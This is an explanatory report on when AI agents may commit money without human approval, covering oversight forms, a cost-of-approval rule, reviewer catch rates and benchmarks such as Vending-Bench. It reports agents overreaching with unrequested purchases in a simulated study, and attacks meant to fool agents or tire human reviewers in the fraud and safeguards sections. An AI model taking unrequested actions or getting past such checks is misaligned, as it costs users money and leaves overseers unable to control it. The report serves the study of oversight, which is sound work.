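# Criteria for deciding when AI agents may make financial decisions without supervision

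## What does it mean for an AI agent to make financial decisions without supervision?

An AI agent makes a financial decision without supervision when the decision takes effect without a person approving it first, even if people set limits beforehand or review the results later. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as payment, ordering or trading software. Businesses use agents to reorder stock, set prices, grant refunds, pay invoices and place trades, all of which commit money. In the past, employees or fixed programs they had written made these commitments. An organisation that brings in an agent has to decide which of them the agent may make without prior approval.

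### How agents differ from older automation

Financial firms automated some decisions long ago. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research centre FinRegLab, gives the example of trading bots, which watch the market and execute trades in certain circumstances. Lenders also use machine-learning models to score loan applicants. A scoring model performs one narrow task and always gives the same score for the same inputs.

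A person may give an AI agent little more than a goal. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes how the agent then works in a cycle, splitting the goal into sub-tasks, selecting and calling tools, observing the intermediate results and revising its approach. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the agent will act the same way again.

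### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose the manager of an online kitchenware shop asks an AI agent to have at least 60 kettles in stock by Friday and spend no more than $900. The agent queries the stock database and finds 22 kettles, so the shop needs 38 more. It then searches suppliers' catalogues. The cheapest supplier charges $19 a kettle but delivers in nine days, which is too late. A second supplier charges $21, delivers in three days and sells only in cartons of ten. The agent chooses four cartons from the second supplier, which cost $870 including $30 for delivery and so are within the limit. It calls the payment tool, the money leaves the account, and the agent records the order number.

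An AI agent commits money only when it calls the payment tool. Every earlier step can be reversed at no cost, so a request for human approval usually belongs just before that call. Quick and colleagues report that when OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent launched in 2025, it needed the user's approval for a purchase, and that OpenAI had trained it to refuse bank transfers. Trials such as Project Vend, in which Anthropic had an agent run a small shop, have given agents more autonomy.

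A larger firm might divide the kettle order among several agents, so that one checks stock, one chooses the supplier and one pays. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, calls this arrangement "orchestration" and treats it as a hidden layer of policy, because changing which agent acts when, or what information each receives, can change the final action even if the underlying model stays the same. An organisation is therefore giving authority to the whole arrangement of model, instructions and tools, and a trial of one arrangement is weak evidence about another.

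### Kinds of financial decision

The kettle order was small, and the shop could probably have cancelled it the same afternoon. Other decisions differ in size, frequency, how easily someone can undo them, and how soon anyone learns whether they were right. The table gives rough, typical values, which vary widely between firms.

| Decision | Size of one decision | Frequency | Can someone undo it? | When the result shows |
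|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying stock | Tens to thousands of dollars | Daily or weekly | Often, at some cost, by cancelling or returning | Weeks, as the goods sell or fail to |
| Setting a price | Cents or dollars per sale, on every sale | Up to many times a day | The price, yes; completed sales, mostly no | Hours to weeks |
| Granting a refund | The price of an item | Many times a day | Rarely in practice | Days |
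| Paying an invoice | Small to very large | Daily | With difficulty, once the money has gone | Days to months, when a supplier complains or an auditor finds an error |
| Lending | Hundreds of dollars to millions | A few to thousands a day | Rarely, once the contract binds the lender | Years |
| Trading | Small to very large | Up to many times a second | By an opposite trade, at whatever the market price then is | Seconds for one trade; months or years for a strategy |

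A small pricing error can add up over many sales. A price that is 50 cents too low costs $1,000 over 2,000 sales, more than the whole kettle order.

Feedback matters most when testing an agent, because a trial can count only the results that have come in. A shop that tries out a refund agent in March can judge most of its decisions by April, but a lender that tries out a credit agent in March will have seen only a few early defaults by the end of the year. By then, the agent may have approved thousands more loans on the same reasoning. If the agent refuses a loan, the lender never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

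### Forms of oversight

Oversight is most complete when a person approves every decision. In the shop, the manager would see each basket and press a button before the agent could pay.

In a looser arrangement, people step in only for exceptions. The agent pays for routine orders and passes unusual ones to the manager, such as when the supplier is new or the price has jumped. *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, from The Stack, quotes a similar definition from a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, which called a system semi-autonomous if it can make a range of decisions alone but needs "human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". How well this works depends on what counts as an exception and whether the agent reliably recognises one. Firms can make missed exceptions less likely by writing the triggers for human review into ordinary software outside the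 agent. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, now asks for clear, risk-based triggers of this kind, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

People can also set limits in advance and review the results later. The main tool is the authority limit, which sets the largest amount, or the kinds of action, that an agent may commit to without approval. The manager might allow any order up to $900 from a list of known suppliers, then read through the week's orders on Monday. Firms usually need a daily or weekly limit as well as a limit on each order, because ten orders of $900 cost $9,000.

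The last form is a stop mechanism, such as a way to cancel the agent's payment card or cut its access to the ordering system. A stop can only limit how many bad decisions follow the first, and its value depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. If an agent grants 40 refunds an hour and a fault goes unseen for three hours, the agent will have granted 120 refunds before anyone stops it.

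Most organisations will combine these, so "without supervision" is a matter of degree. The same agent may grant refunds up to $50 alone, need approval above that, and have no access to supplier payments. Under the definition given at the start, only the small refunds are unsupervised decisions. Han sets out four levels of delegated authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. At these levels, a credit agent would respectively retrieve an applicant's data, recommend terms, issue terms that someone has approved, and approve, deny or price the loan alone. The model may be the same at each level, but a lender whose agent denies loans must be able to explain and reconstruct each denial afterwards, which is much more demanding than checking a summary.

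For many uses, human approval of every small step is impractical. Julia Leung, head of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, The Standard reported in *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The SFC prefers controls proportionate to an application's authority and potential impact, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026).

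### The statistics of a small trial

Deciding whether to give an agent more authority means using a limited number of its past decisions to predict how good its future ones will be. Invented numbers for the kettle shop can illustrate the few statistical ideas needed to understand this problem.

Suppose the agent makes ten purchases, and the shop's profits on them, in dollars, are 120, 80, 150, −50, 100, 60, 140, 90, 110 and 200. The average is $100. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread (how far single results tend to lie from the average), is $66.

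Ten other purchases would have given a different average, so $100 is an estimate of the true average, which the shop would approach over a very large number of purchases. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For ten results, the 95% interval extends on either side of the average by 2.26 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of ten, or about $47, so it runs from $53 to $147. If results roughly follow a bell curve, intervals calculated this way contain the true average in 95% of trials.

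Now suppose that the shop had fixed an acceptance threshold before the trial, meaning the result that an agent must reach to receive authority. It chose an average profit of $80 per purchase. The agent's $100 passes, but chance can produce two kinds of error:

- False acceptance is giving authority to an agent that does not in truth meet the standard. An agent with a true average of $60 and the same spread would still score $80 or more in about one ten-purchase trial in six.
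- False rejection is refusing authority to an agent that does in truth meet the standard. An agent with a true average of $100 would score below $80 equally often, again in about one trial in six.

More purchases make both errors rarer. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances at the price of more false rejections.

These calculations assume that the ten results are typical of what the agent does. In finance, that assumption often fails because of tail losses, which are rare and much larger than usual losses. For example, an agent might pay $10,000 in advance to a nonexistent supplier in one purchase out of 200. That is an average loss of $50 per purchase, which lowers the agent's true average from $100 to about $50. But a trial of ten purchases has a 95% chance of including no such loss. The agent would pass the $80 threshold in about four trials out of five, and each pass would be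 a false acceptance. The true average also lies just below the confidence interval of $53 to $147, because the formula uses only the spread among the ten results.

If an authority limit prevents the agent from paying more than $900 for any order, the same mistake costs at most $900, or $4.50 per purchase on average. As long as the ordinary orders all fit under the limit, the true average is about $95, and the agent now meets the standard. Whether an agent is good enough can therefore depend as much on the limits placed on it as on the quality of its choices.

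### How far financial firms use agents

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI agents, mostly because they ask different firms about different things. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were using agentic AI in some form, with 29% running pilots and 23% at more mature stages. Use was higher among fintechs, which are technology-led financial firms, than among traditional institutions (57% compared with 45%). The firms volunteered and rated themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. It also found that the most common uses of AI in general were internal, such as process automation and software engineering, so the 52% is a poor measure of how many agents can move money.

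The best evidence on that point comes from the fourth UK survey of AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. It adds that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which is two firms if that share refers to the same 105. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

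Estimates of agentic AI use in Hong Kong finance depend on which firms are surveyed. The SFC surveyed 20 large financial firms in July and August 2026 and found that 30% (six firms) used agentic AI and 25% (five firms) were piloting it, The Standard reported. Some of the uses were related to trading, while others included data retrieval, drafting and software development, according to HK01. The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, using evidence gathered between January and July, found that only 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI, while 56% planned to, according to Zhou (2026), in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*.

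Two consultancies with a commercial interest in the subject also report that use is at an early stage. Capgemini surveyed more than 1,000 respondents and found that 10% of banks and insurers were deploying agents at scale, while 80% of firms were at the idea or pilot stage, as Computer Weekly reported in *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development*. Boston Consulting Group examined 26 systemically important banks and found that agents made up no more than a tenth of AI applications at 88% of them, according to Börsianer's *Banken* (2026).

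A finding from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict the British result. The Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The likeliest explanation is that "autonomy" covers both an agent that searches a database without asking and one that lends money, though only the second would worry a bank's risk officer. The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, likewise describes banks as generally quick to adopt AI in operations and risk management but more cautious about using it for core financial decisions in customer-facing business.

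## When is it worth having a person approve each decision?

Having a person approve each decision is worthwhile when the errors that person stops would cost more than the checking. An organisation can work out the break-even point from a few estimates. The share of errors that reviewers catch is the hardest to estimate accurately, and in experiments it is often well under half.

### The cost-of-approval rule

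Suppose an AI agent makes costly errors in a share p of its decisions, and each error loses L on average. If nobody checks, errors cost p × L per decision.

Approval reduces this loss but adds costs of its own. A reviewer catches a share r of the errors, so the errors that remain cost p × (1 − r) × L. Each review costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. The reviewer will also block some sound decisions. If she blocks a share f of them and each mistaken block costs M, such as the profit on kettles that arrived too late to sell, that adds (1 − p) × f × M, because 1 − p is the share of decisions that are sound. Approval is the cheaper choice when

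p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + c + (1 − p) × f × M

Subtracting p × (1 − r) × L from both sides gives the rule:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

On the left is the loss that the reviewer prevents, and on the right is what the reviewing costs.

Suppose that 2% of the orders placed by the kettle shop's agent are costly errors, and that the manager catches 60% of them. Each review costs $4, which covers three minutes of her time at $40 an hour and $2 for the delay. She also wrongly blocks 1% of sound orders, at a cost of $10 each. The right side is then $4 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $10, or about $4.10, and the left side is 0.012 × L. Approval is therefore worth having when an error costs more than about $340. If the manager catches only 20% of errors, that threshold rises to about $1,025. This is more than the $900 limit on any order, so she would do better to let the agent order alone.

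For small decisions, the agent can make many mistakes before human approval saves more money than it costs. With refunds of up to $50 and the same reviewer, the agent would have to get about 14% of refunds wrong to reach that point, even if every error lost the full $50.

Simpler versions of this rule are common. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a standard cost-loss model, with references going back to 1977, in which review is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds c divided by L. The model assumes that the reviewer catches every fault and blocks nothing by mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, and finds that if review costs enough or leaves enough errors, it isn't worthwhile at any error rate.

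Errors also differ in size, so r should be the share of the potential loss that reviewers prevent. Suppose an agent makes nine duplicate payments of $20 and one payment of $2,000 to a fake supplier. A reviewer who catches only the duplicates has found 90% of the errors but prevented about 8% of the loss.

### Estimating the error rate and the cost of a review

An agent's own confidence is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models recorded cases, including loan applications and hotel bookings. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. From these choices, the researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's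 average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but on some loan applications it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points.

The models were mostly small, and newer models may judge themselves better. In the loan cases, a decision counted as correct if it matched the lender's recorded decision, whether or not the borrower would have repaid. But an organisation that lets the agent choose when to ask for help is relying on this kind of self-assessment. It should instead estimate p from the agent's record on the organisation's own cases.

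Counting only the reviewer's time underestimates the cost of a review. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites figures from Google, where a developer spends about 60 minutes getting a software change through review. Delay can also cost more than labour. If a $10,000 trading opportunity loses 0.1% of its value while a trader reads the request, the delay costs $10.

The timing of the check also affects how much time is lost. A request for approval just before payment protects the money, but in a long task it may come after the agent has spent an hour working from a misread stock count. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when to interrupt such tasks by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the steps after it. They then had 48 people supervise agents both with checks at the calculated points and with one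 check at the end. The checks at the calculated points cut completion time by 13.54%.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The clearest measurements come from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many the reviewers stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions (r in the rule) and 5.9% of the required ones (f). About a third of these participants approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass or $12 travel insurance.

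Some participants may have thought the insurance was a good idea, which would make them look like worse reviewers than they were. But the set-up also made their job easier, because more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Someone who sees problems that often has more reason to stay alert than a manager who sees a problem in one of every 50 orders.

Yan's value for f, the rate of mistaken blocks, matters when a mistaken block is expensive. If blocking a sound order costs the kettle shop $200 in lost sales, a 6% rate costs about $12 per decision, three times the cost of the review itself. Approval then saves money only when an error costs more than about $1,300.

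Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower value for r. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and, in its manual mode, asks the user's permission to run commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

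Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was announcing that checker as its new default. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Those low stakes may explain a low average, but they don't explain the decline during a session as easily, because the stakes were the same throughout.

People also miss many errors when they check human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes older trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers. In one, 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten errors, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

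The table applies these detection rates to the kettle shop, keeping its other numbers the same.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Approval pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public approving a simulated assistant's actions (Yan) | 60% | $340 |
| Peer reviewers of scientific papers, 522-person trial | 29% | $710 |
| Software testers, early in a session (Anthropic) | 17% | $1,200 |
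| Software testers, after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | 5% | $4,100 |

These reviewers were checking errands, papers and code, so a firm should measure its own staff before relying on any row. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, but a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a better test, in which the firm slips materially wrong proposals into the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch, and blocks any they miss before they take effect.

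Many users no longer approve each action. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder reported in February 2026, based on Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

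People may stop checking an agent's work for reasons other than growing trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had stopped because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of these cases the user had switched on automatic approval, but in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

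### Buying better review

A firm can raise r, the share of errors that review catches, by spending more on each review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this trade-off with an AI reviewer that checked briefs against companies' financial statements and could look up a limited number of lines. The reviewer caught 32% of planted defects with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If a look-up costs $1 and 2% of briefs contain an error, one look-up gives the largest net saving when each error loses $500, but nine look-ups give the largest when each error loses $1,000. A firm should therefore decide how thoroughly to check as well as whether to check, since a quick check of every decision may be the worst use of the money.

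The experiment gives no direct evidence about people, but better tools can help them too. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites relevant evidence to people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who hasn't responded. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%. In the kettle shop, a manager who sees the stock count, the supplier's history and last month's price beside each order would probably catch more errors than one who sees only the total and an approve button.

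### Where the rule fails

The rule compares average costs, so a firm that follows it may accept a serious chance of bankruptcy. Suppose the shop has $50,000 in the bank and, once in 10,000 orders, the agent commits it to a $60,000 purchase that it can't cancel. The average loss is $6 an order. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors saves $3.60 an order and costs $4.10, so approval doesn't pay. Yet over 5,000 orders, the chance of at least one such purchase is 39% without approval and 18% with it, which is still far too high for most owners. The $900 limit would prevent these purchases at almost no cost per order.

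Errors may also share a cause. If a supplier starts listing prices per carton instead of per kettle, the agent may misread every order until somebody notices. If the manager had an independent 60% chance of catching each error, she would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the first five, and could then stop the agent. Review would then be worth more than the rule implies, and she would need to check only a sample of orders. But if she misses the first error because the order looks normal, she will probably miss the next 40 for the same reason. A daily limit on total spending would still apply even if she missed every error.

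*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this kind of spread in a simple model, where errors pass from one unreviewed action to the next. When the harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review nothing if errors don't spread, but about a fifth of actions if they do. The parameters are illustrative, but the model shows why a firm might check a sample of actions even when the average harm from an error is less than the cost of a review.

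Fraud makes the estimate of p unreliable. A 2% error rate on ordinary invoices is weak evidence about invoices that a criminal has designed to fool the agent, and the criminal can reuse a design that works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with goals that included financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running with the automated checker, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. If each attempt had an independent 5.83% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

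Human approval may offer little protection against attackers, because they can target the reviewer as well as the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A list of approved payees is a stronger defence, provided the agent can't edit it.

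In lending, much of the harm falls on customers. A lender that refuses a sound borrower may lose a few hundred dollars in interest, while the borrower may lose a house. If L includes only the lender's loss, the rule will undervalue review. The lender should include the borrower's loss too, but even then an average can hide errors that fall mainly on one group.

Approval is also worth more when no one can undo the action. If the shop can return unwanted kettles and recover 80% of the price, a $900 mistake costs $180, and the manager can catch it in a Monday review without delaying any orders. If the agent has paid a fraudster, a Monday review is too late to recover the money. A firm can sometimes make such a payment reversible by holding it for a day. If it can't, and the loss would be severe, it is safer to prevent the agent from taking the action.

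*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts these controls in order. Software first blocks the most dangerous actions unconditionally, then allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether it can be reversed. The shop could add a ban on unlisted suppliers to its $900 limit, and raise the limit as evidence builds up. The Financial Stability Board's June draft similarly matches human oversight to the importance, risk and autonomy of each use.

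Organisations may find it hard to commit to such rules. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the assistant then asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Seeing fewer requests did not make people more careful either. A third group, which saw only the ten actions that an AI model had passed to them, approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among those who saw all 18. For an action that could ruin the firm, "never" is therefore a more reliable control than "ask", because people may approve the action when asked.

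### Decisions that should always stay with people

Some decisions may need a person even if the calculation favours the agent. Someone whose bank refuses a mortgage can ask a loan officer for reasons and argue that the file is missing something. The bank can discipline the officer for carelessness, and a court can question them. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), which studied how bank staff and outside agencies work with automated credit models, argues that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. An applicant with an unusual income, for example, may resemble few of the borrowers in the model's data.

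The main objection to having a person approve each decision is that it often secures neither fairness nor accountability. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested fairness with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from.

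These professionals departed from the advice almost half the time, but their disagreement had little to do with whether the advice was discriminatory. A bank that counted how often its staff overruled the system would have concluded that oversight was working well. Changing the system helped more. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

Having a person approve each decision can also fail to provide real accountability. Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning or reproduce its decision. In his credit experiment, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold, so an auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the earlier refusal. An officer who had signed off on that refusal could be blamed for it without being able to explain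 it.

The objection is convincing when approval is nominal, but much weaker when the reviewer really decides. A firm whose reviewers approve everything should treat those decisions as unsupervised. The experiment on discrimination measured whether professionals corrected biased advice, not whether an applicant is better off with a reviewer who must give reasons and can reverse a refusal. For accountability, such a reviewer seems worth paying for even if they prevent few errors, and the law will sometimes require one anyway. For fairness, the lender also needs to test the agent's decisions across groups of applicants, since the reviewer may share the agent's biases.

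Thorough review costs more per case than quick approval, so a lender has to choose which cases get it. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, and 100 are ambiguous or likely to be refused. Having a person quickly approve all 1,000 would cost $4,000 at $4 each. For $2,000, a loan officer paid $40 an hour could spend 30 minutes on each of the 100, with the full file and the authority to overrule the agent.

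## What should an agent's results be compared with?

An organisation should usually compare an AI agent with whatever would otherwise make the decisions, allowing for the mistakes that alternative would make. The choice of comparator, which may be a person, process, simple rule or market index, can reverse the conclusion about how well the agent performs. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the leading AI model finishes the year with 33 times its starting money, but that is only about a quarter of what a good strategy might earn.

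### Possible comparators

Suppose the kettle shop's agent has earned an average profit of $100 per order over a long trial, before labour and running costs. The table gives invented results for six comparators, measured the same way.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|
| The average employee | Does the agent choose as well as the people who do the job now? | $90 |
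| An expert buyer | How much better could the decisions be? | $130 |
| The present process, with its errors | Would the shop gain by switching? | $80 |
| A simple rule | Does the job need an AI agent at all? | $95 |
| Doing nothing (for investments, a passive index) | Is the activity worth the money? | $0 |
| The same agent with human approval | Does the approval step pay for itself? | $103 |

The employee earns $90 an order when she is at her desk. The present process earns $80 an order, because nobody reordered during the fortnight she was on holiday and two people ordered the same cartons. An agent would replace the whole process, so $80 is the better figure for deciding whether to switch.

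An expert's results show how much room there is for improvement, but they are a poor threshold for accepting an agent unless the shop could hire the expert. A shop that insisted on $130 would reject an agent that achieves $100 and keep a process that achieves $80. But if a firm already sends its largest contracts to a specialist, she is the present process for those contracts, and the agent should have to match her results on them.

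Firms often forget to compare the agent with a simple rule. The shop could write a few lines of ordinary software that, whenever stock falls below 25 kettles, order enough to bring it back to 60 from the cheapest supplier that can deliver in five days. It would cost almost nothing to run and do the same thing every time. If it earns $95 an order, most of the agent's advantage over the present process comes from ordering on time, which doesn't require a language model.

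For investments, the usual comparison is with an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index, so nobody has to pick them. Even an agent that picks shares badly can make money in a rising market. Suppose a firm's traders earned 8% last year, its agent earned 12% and the index rose 15%. The agent beat the traders, but if the risks were similar, the firm would have done better by buying the fund instead.

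These comparisons help a firm decide whether to use an agent. To decide whether the agent may act alone, the firm also needs results for the same agent with a person approving each decision. The kettle shop earns $103 an order when the manager reviews the agent's orders, because the manager stops some bad ones, but each review costs $4, which leaves $99. The shop earns $100 an order when the agent orders alone, so it is $1 an order better off without the reviews.

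### How much worse the agent may be

An agent that makes slightly worse decisions than a person may still be worth using because it is cheaper. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse the agent may be than the comparator and still count as good enough. Medical researchers use the same idea when they accept a slightly less effective drug because it has milder side effects.

If money is the only consideration, the margin should be no larger than the saving:

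largest margin = cost of the comparator − cost of the agent

The manager spends 15 minutes on each order, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. The agent costs $1 an order in model fees and $2 for its share of her weekly review. Setting up and testing the agent costs $3,000, or $3 an order if it places 1,000 orders before the shop replaces it. The agent therefore costs $6 an order, $4 less than the manager. If the present process earns $80 an order, the agent has to earn at least $76 to match it. At $76 the shop gains nothing by switching, so the owner might require $78, a margin of $2.

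Firms can easily overstate the saving. The $10 labour saving is real only if the manager does something worth $10 with the 15 minutes. If faster ordering keeps kettles on the shelf, the agent's average profit already includes the extra sales, so adding them to the margin would count them twice.

A trial has to show that the agent's shortfall is smaller than the margin. Finding no clear difference is not enough. Suppose the shop keeps the full $4 margin and finds that the agent earned $1 less per order than the present process, with a 95% confidence interval from $9 less to $7 more. The interval includes zero, so the trial found no clear difference, but the agent fails because a shortfall of $9 is still plausible. Now suppose a longer trial finds a shortfall of $2, with an interval from $3 less to $1 less. That agent almost certainly earns less per order than the present process, but it passes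 because even a $3 shortfall is less than the $4 it saves.

When the comparator is cheaper than the agent, the agent has to earn enough extra to cover the difference in cost. The simple rule earns $95 an order and costs almost nothing to run. The agent costs $6 an order, so it has to earn at least $101. It earns $100, which is $1 too little, even though it is $20 more than the present process earns.

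Margins can also add up. If the shop compares each new version of the agent with the last one and allows profit to fall by $4 an order each time, five replacements could lower profit by $20 an order without any version failing. Medical researchers call this biocreep. The shop can prevent it by comparing every version with the original process or with the best one so far.

A saving justifies accepting worse results from an agent only when the organisation itself bears the resulting losses. A lender that saves $30 of staff time on each application can sensibly accept $30 less profit on each. But the saving doesn't compensate an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses, so the lender should decide separately how many additional wrongful refusals to allow, and it may decide to allow none.

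### Vending-Bench

The first version of the vending-machine simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), shows how much can depend on what an agent is compared with and how it is scored. Each agent started with $500 and a machine that cost $2 a day to run. It searched for wholesalers, emailed them orders, and told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies.

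The simulator calculated each product's daily sales from three hidden numbers: a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 15%. The simulator then adjusted for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and added random noise.

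A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which counted cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

The human baseline was one person who did the task for five hours through a chat interface and finished with $844.05. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($2,217.93) and o3-mini ($906.86), had a higher average than the person.

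On average, o3-mini earned more than the person in total but less per day. The person earned $344 in 67 simulated days, or $5.14 a day, and was still making sales at the end. The o3-mini runs earned an average of $407, but they lasted at least 86 days on average, counting only the time until their sales stopped, so their profit was at most $4.73 a day. Sonnet earned more than the person even per day.

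Sonnet leads the person only if unsold stock is counted. In cash alone, the two did about equally well. Sonnet's most successful run had kept buying products when it could have restocked from storage. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, but comparing that run with the person's result is unfair to the models because the person had only one run and so only one chance to do badly.

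*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, changed both the task and the scoring. A run now covers a simulated year, and only the final bank balance counts, so agents get no credit for unsold stock. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions state exactly how it will be scored.

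The new version has a much higher standard of comparison. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,018. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. The highest score in November was $16,484, for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

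The table compares the February and November models with four possible standards. The second row assumes that the person from the first version kept earning $5.14 a day for a year. That estimate is rough because the rules have changed and a person would probably improve with practice.

| Comparator | Final balance | Claude Opus 4.6 ($8,018) | Gemini 4 Carbon ($16,484) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the $500 and never opening | $500 | 16 times as much | 33 times as much |
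| The person from the first version, over a year | About $2,400 | 3.4 times as much | 6.9 times as much |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 52% | 106% |
| Estimated strong strategy | $63,000 | 13% | 26% |

Either model should please an owner who would otherwise leave the machine switched off, while an owner who could hire a skilled operator might reject both. However, the $63,000 is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not the measured result of a person who ran the machine for a year. It is therefore more useful for showing how much money the models leave unearned than for setting a threshold.

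Comparing an agent with the best available model has a different drawback, which is that the standard keeps changing. Andon Labs' trend line for the leading models rises by $822 a month. Newer versions aren't always better, either. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while the older Opus 5 averaged $11,182. With only five or six runs per model, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but it is a reason to compare a new version with the one it would replace.

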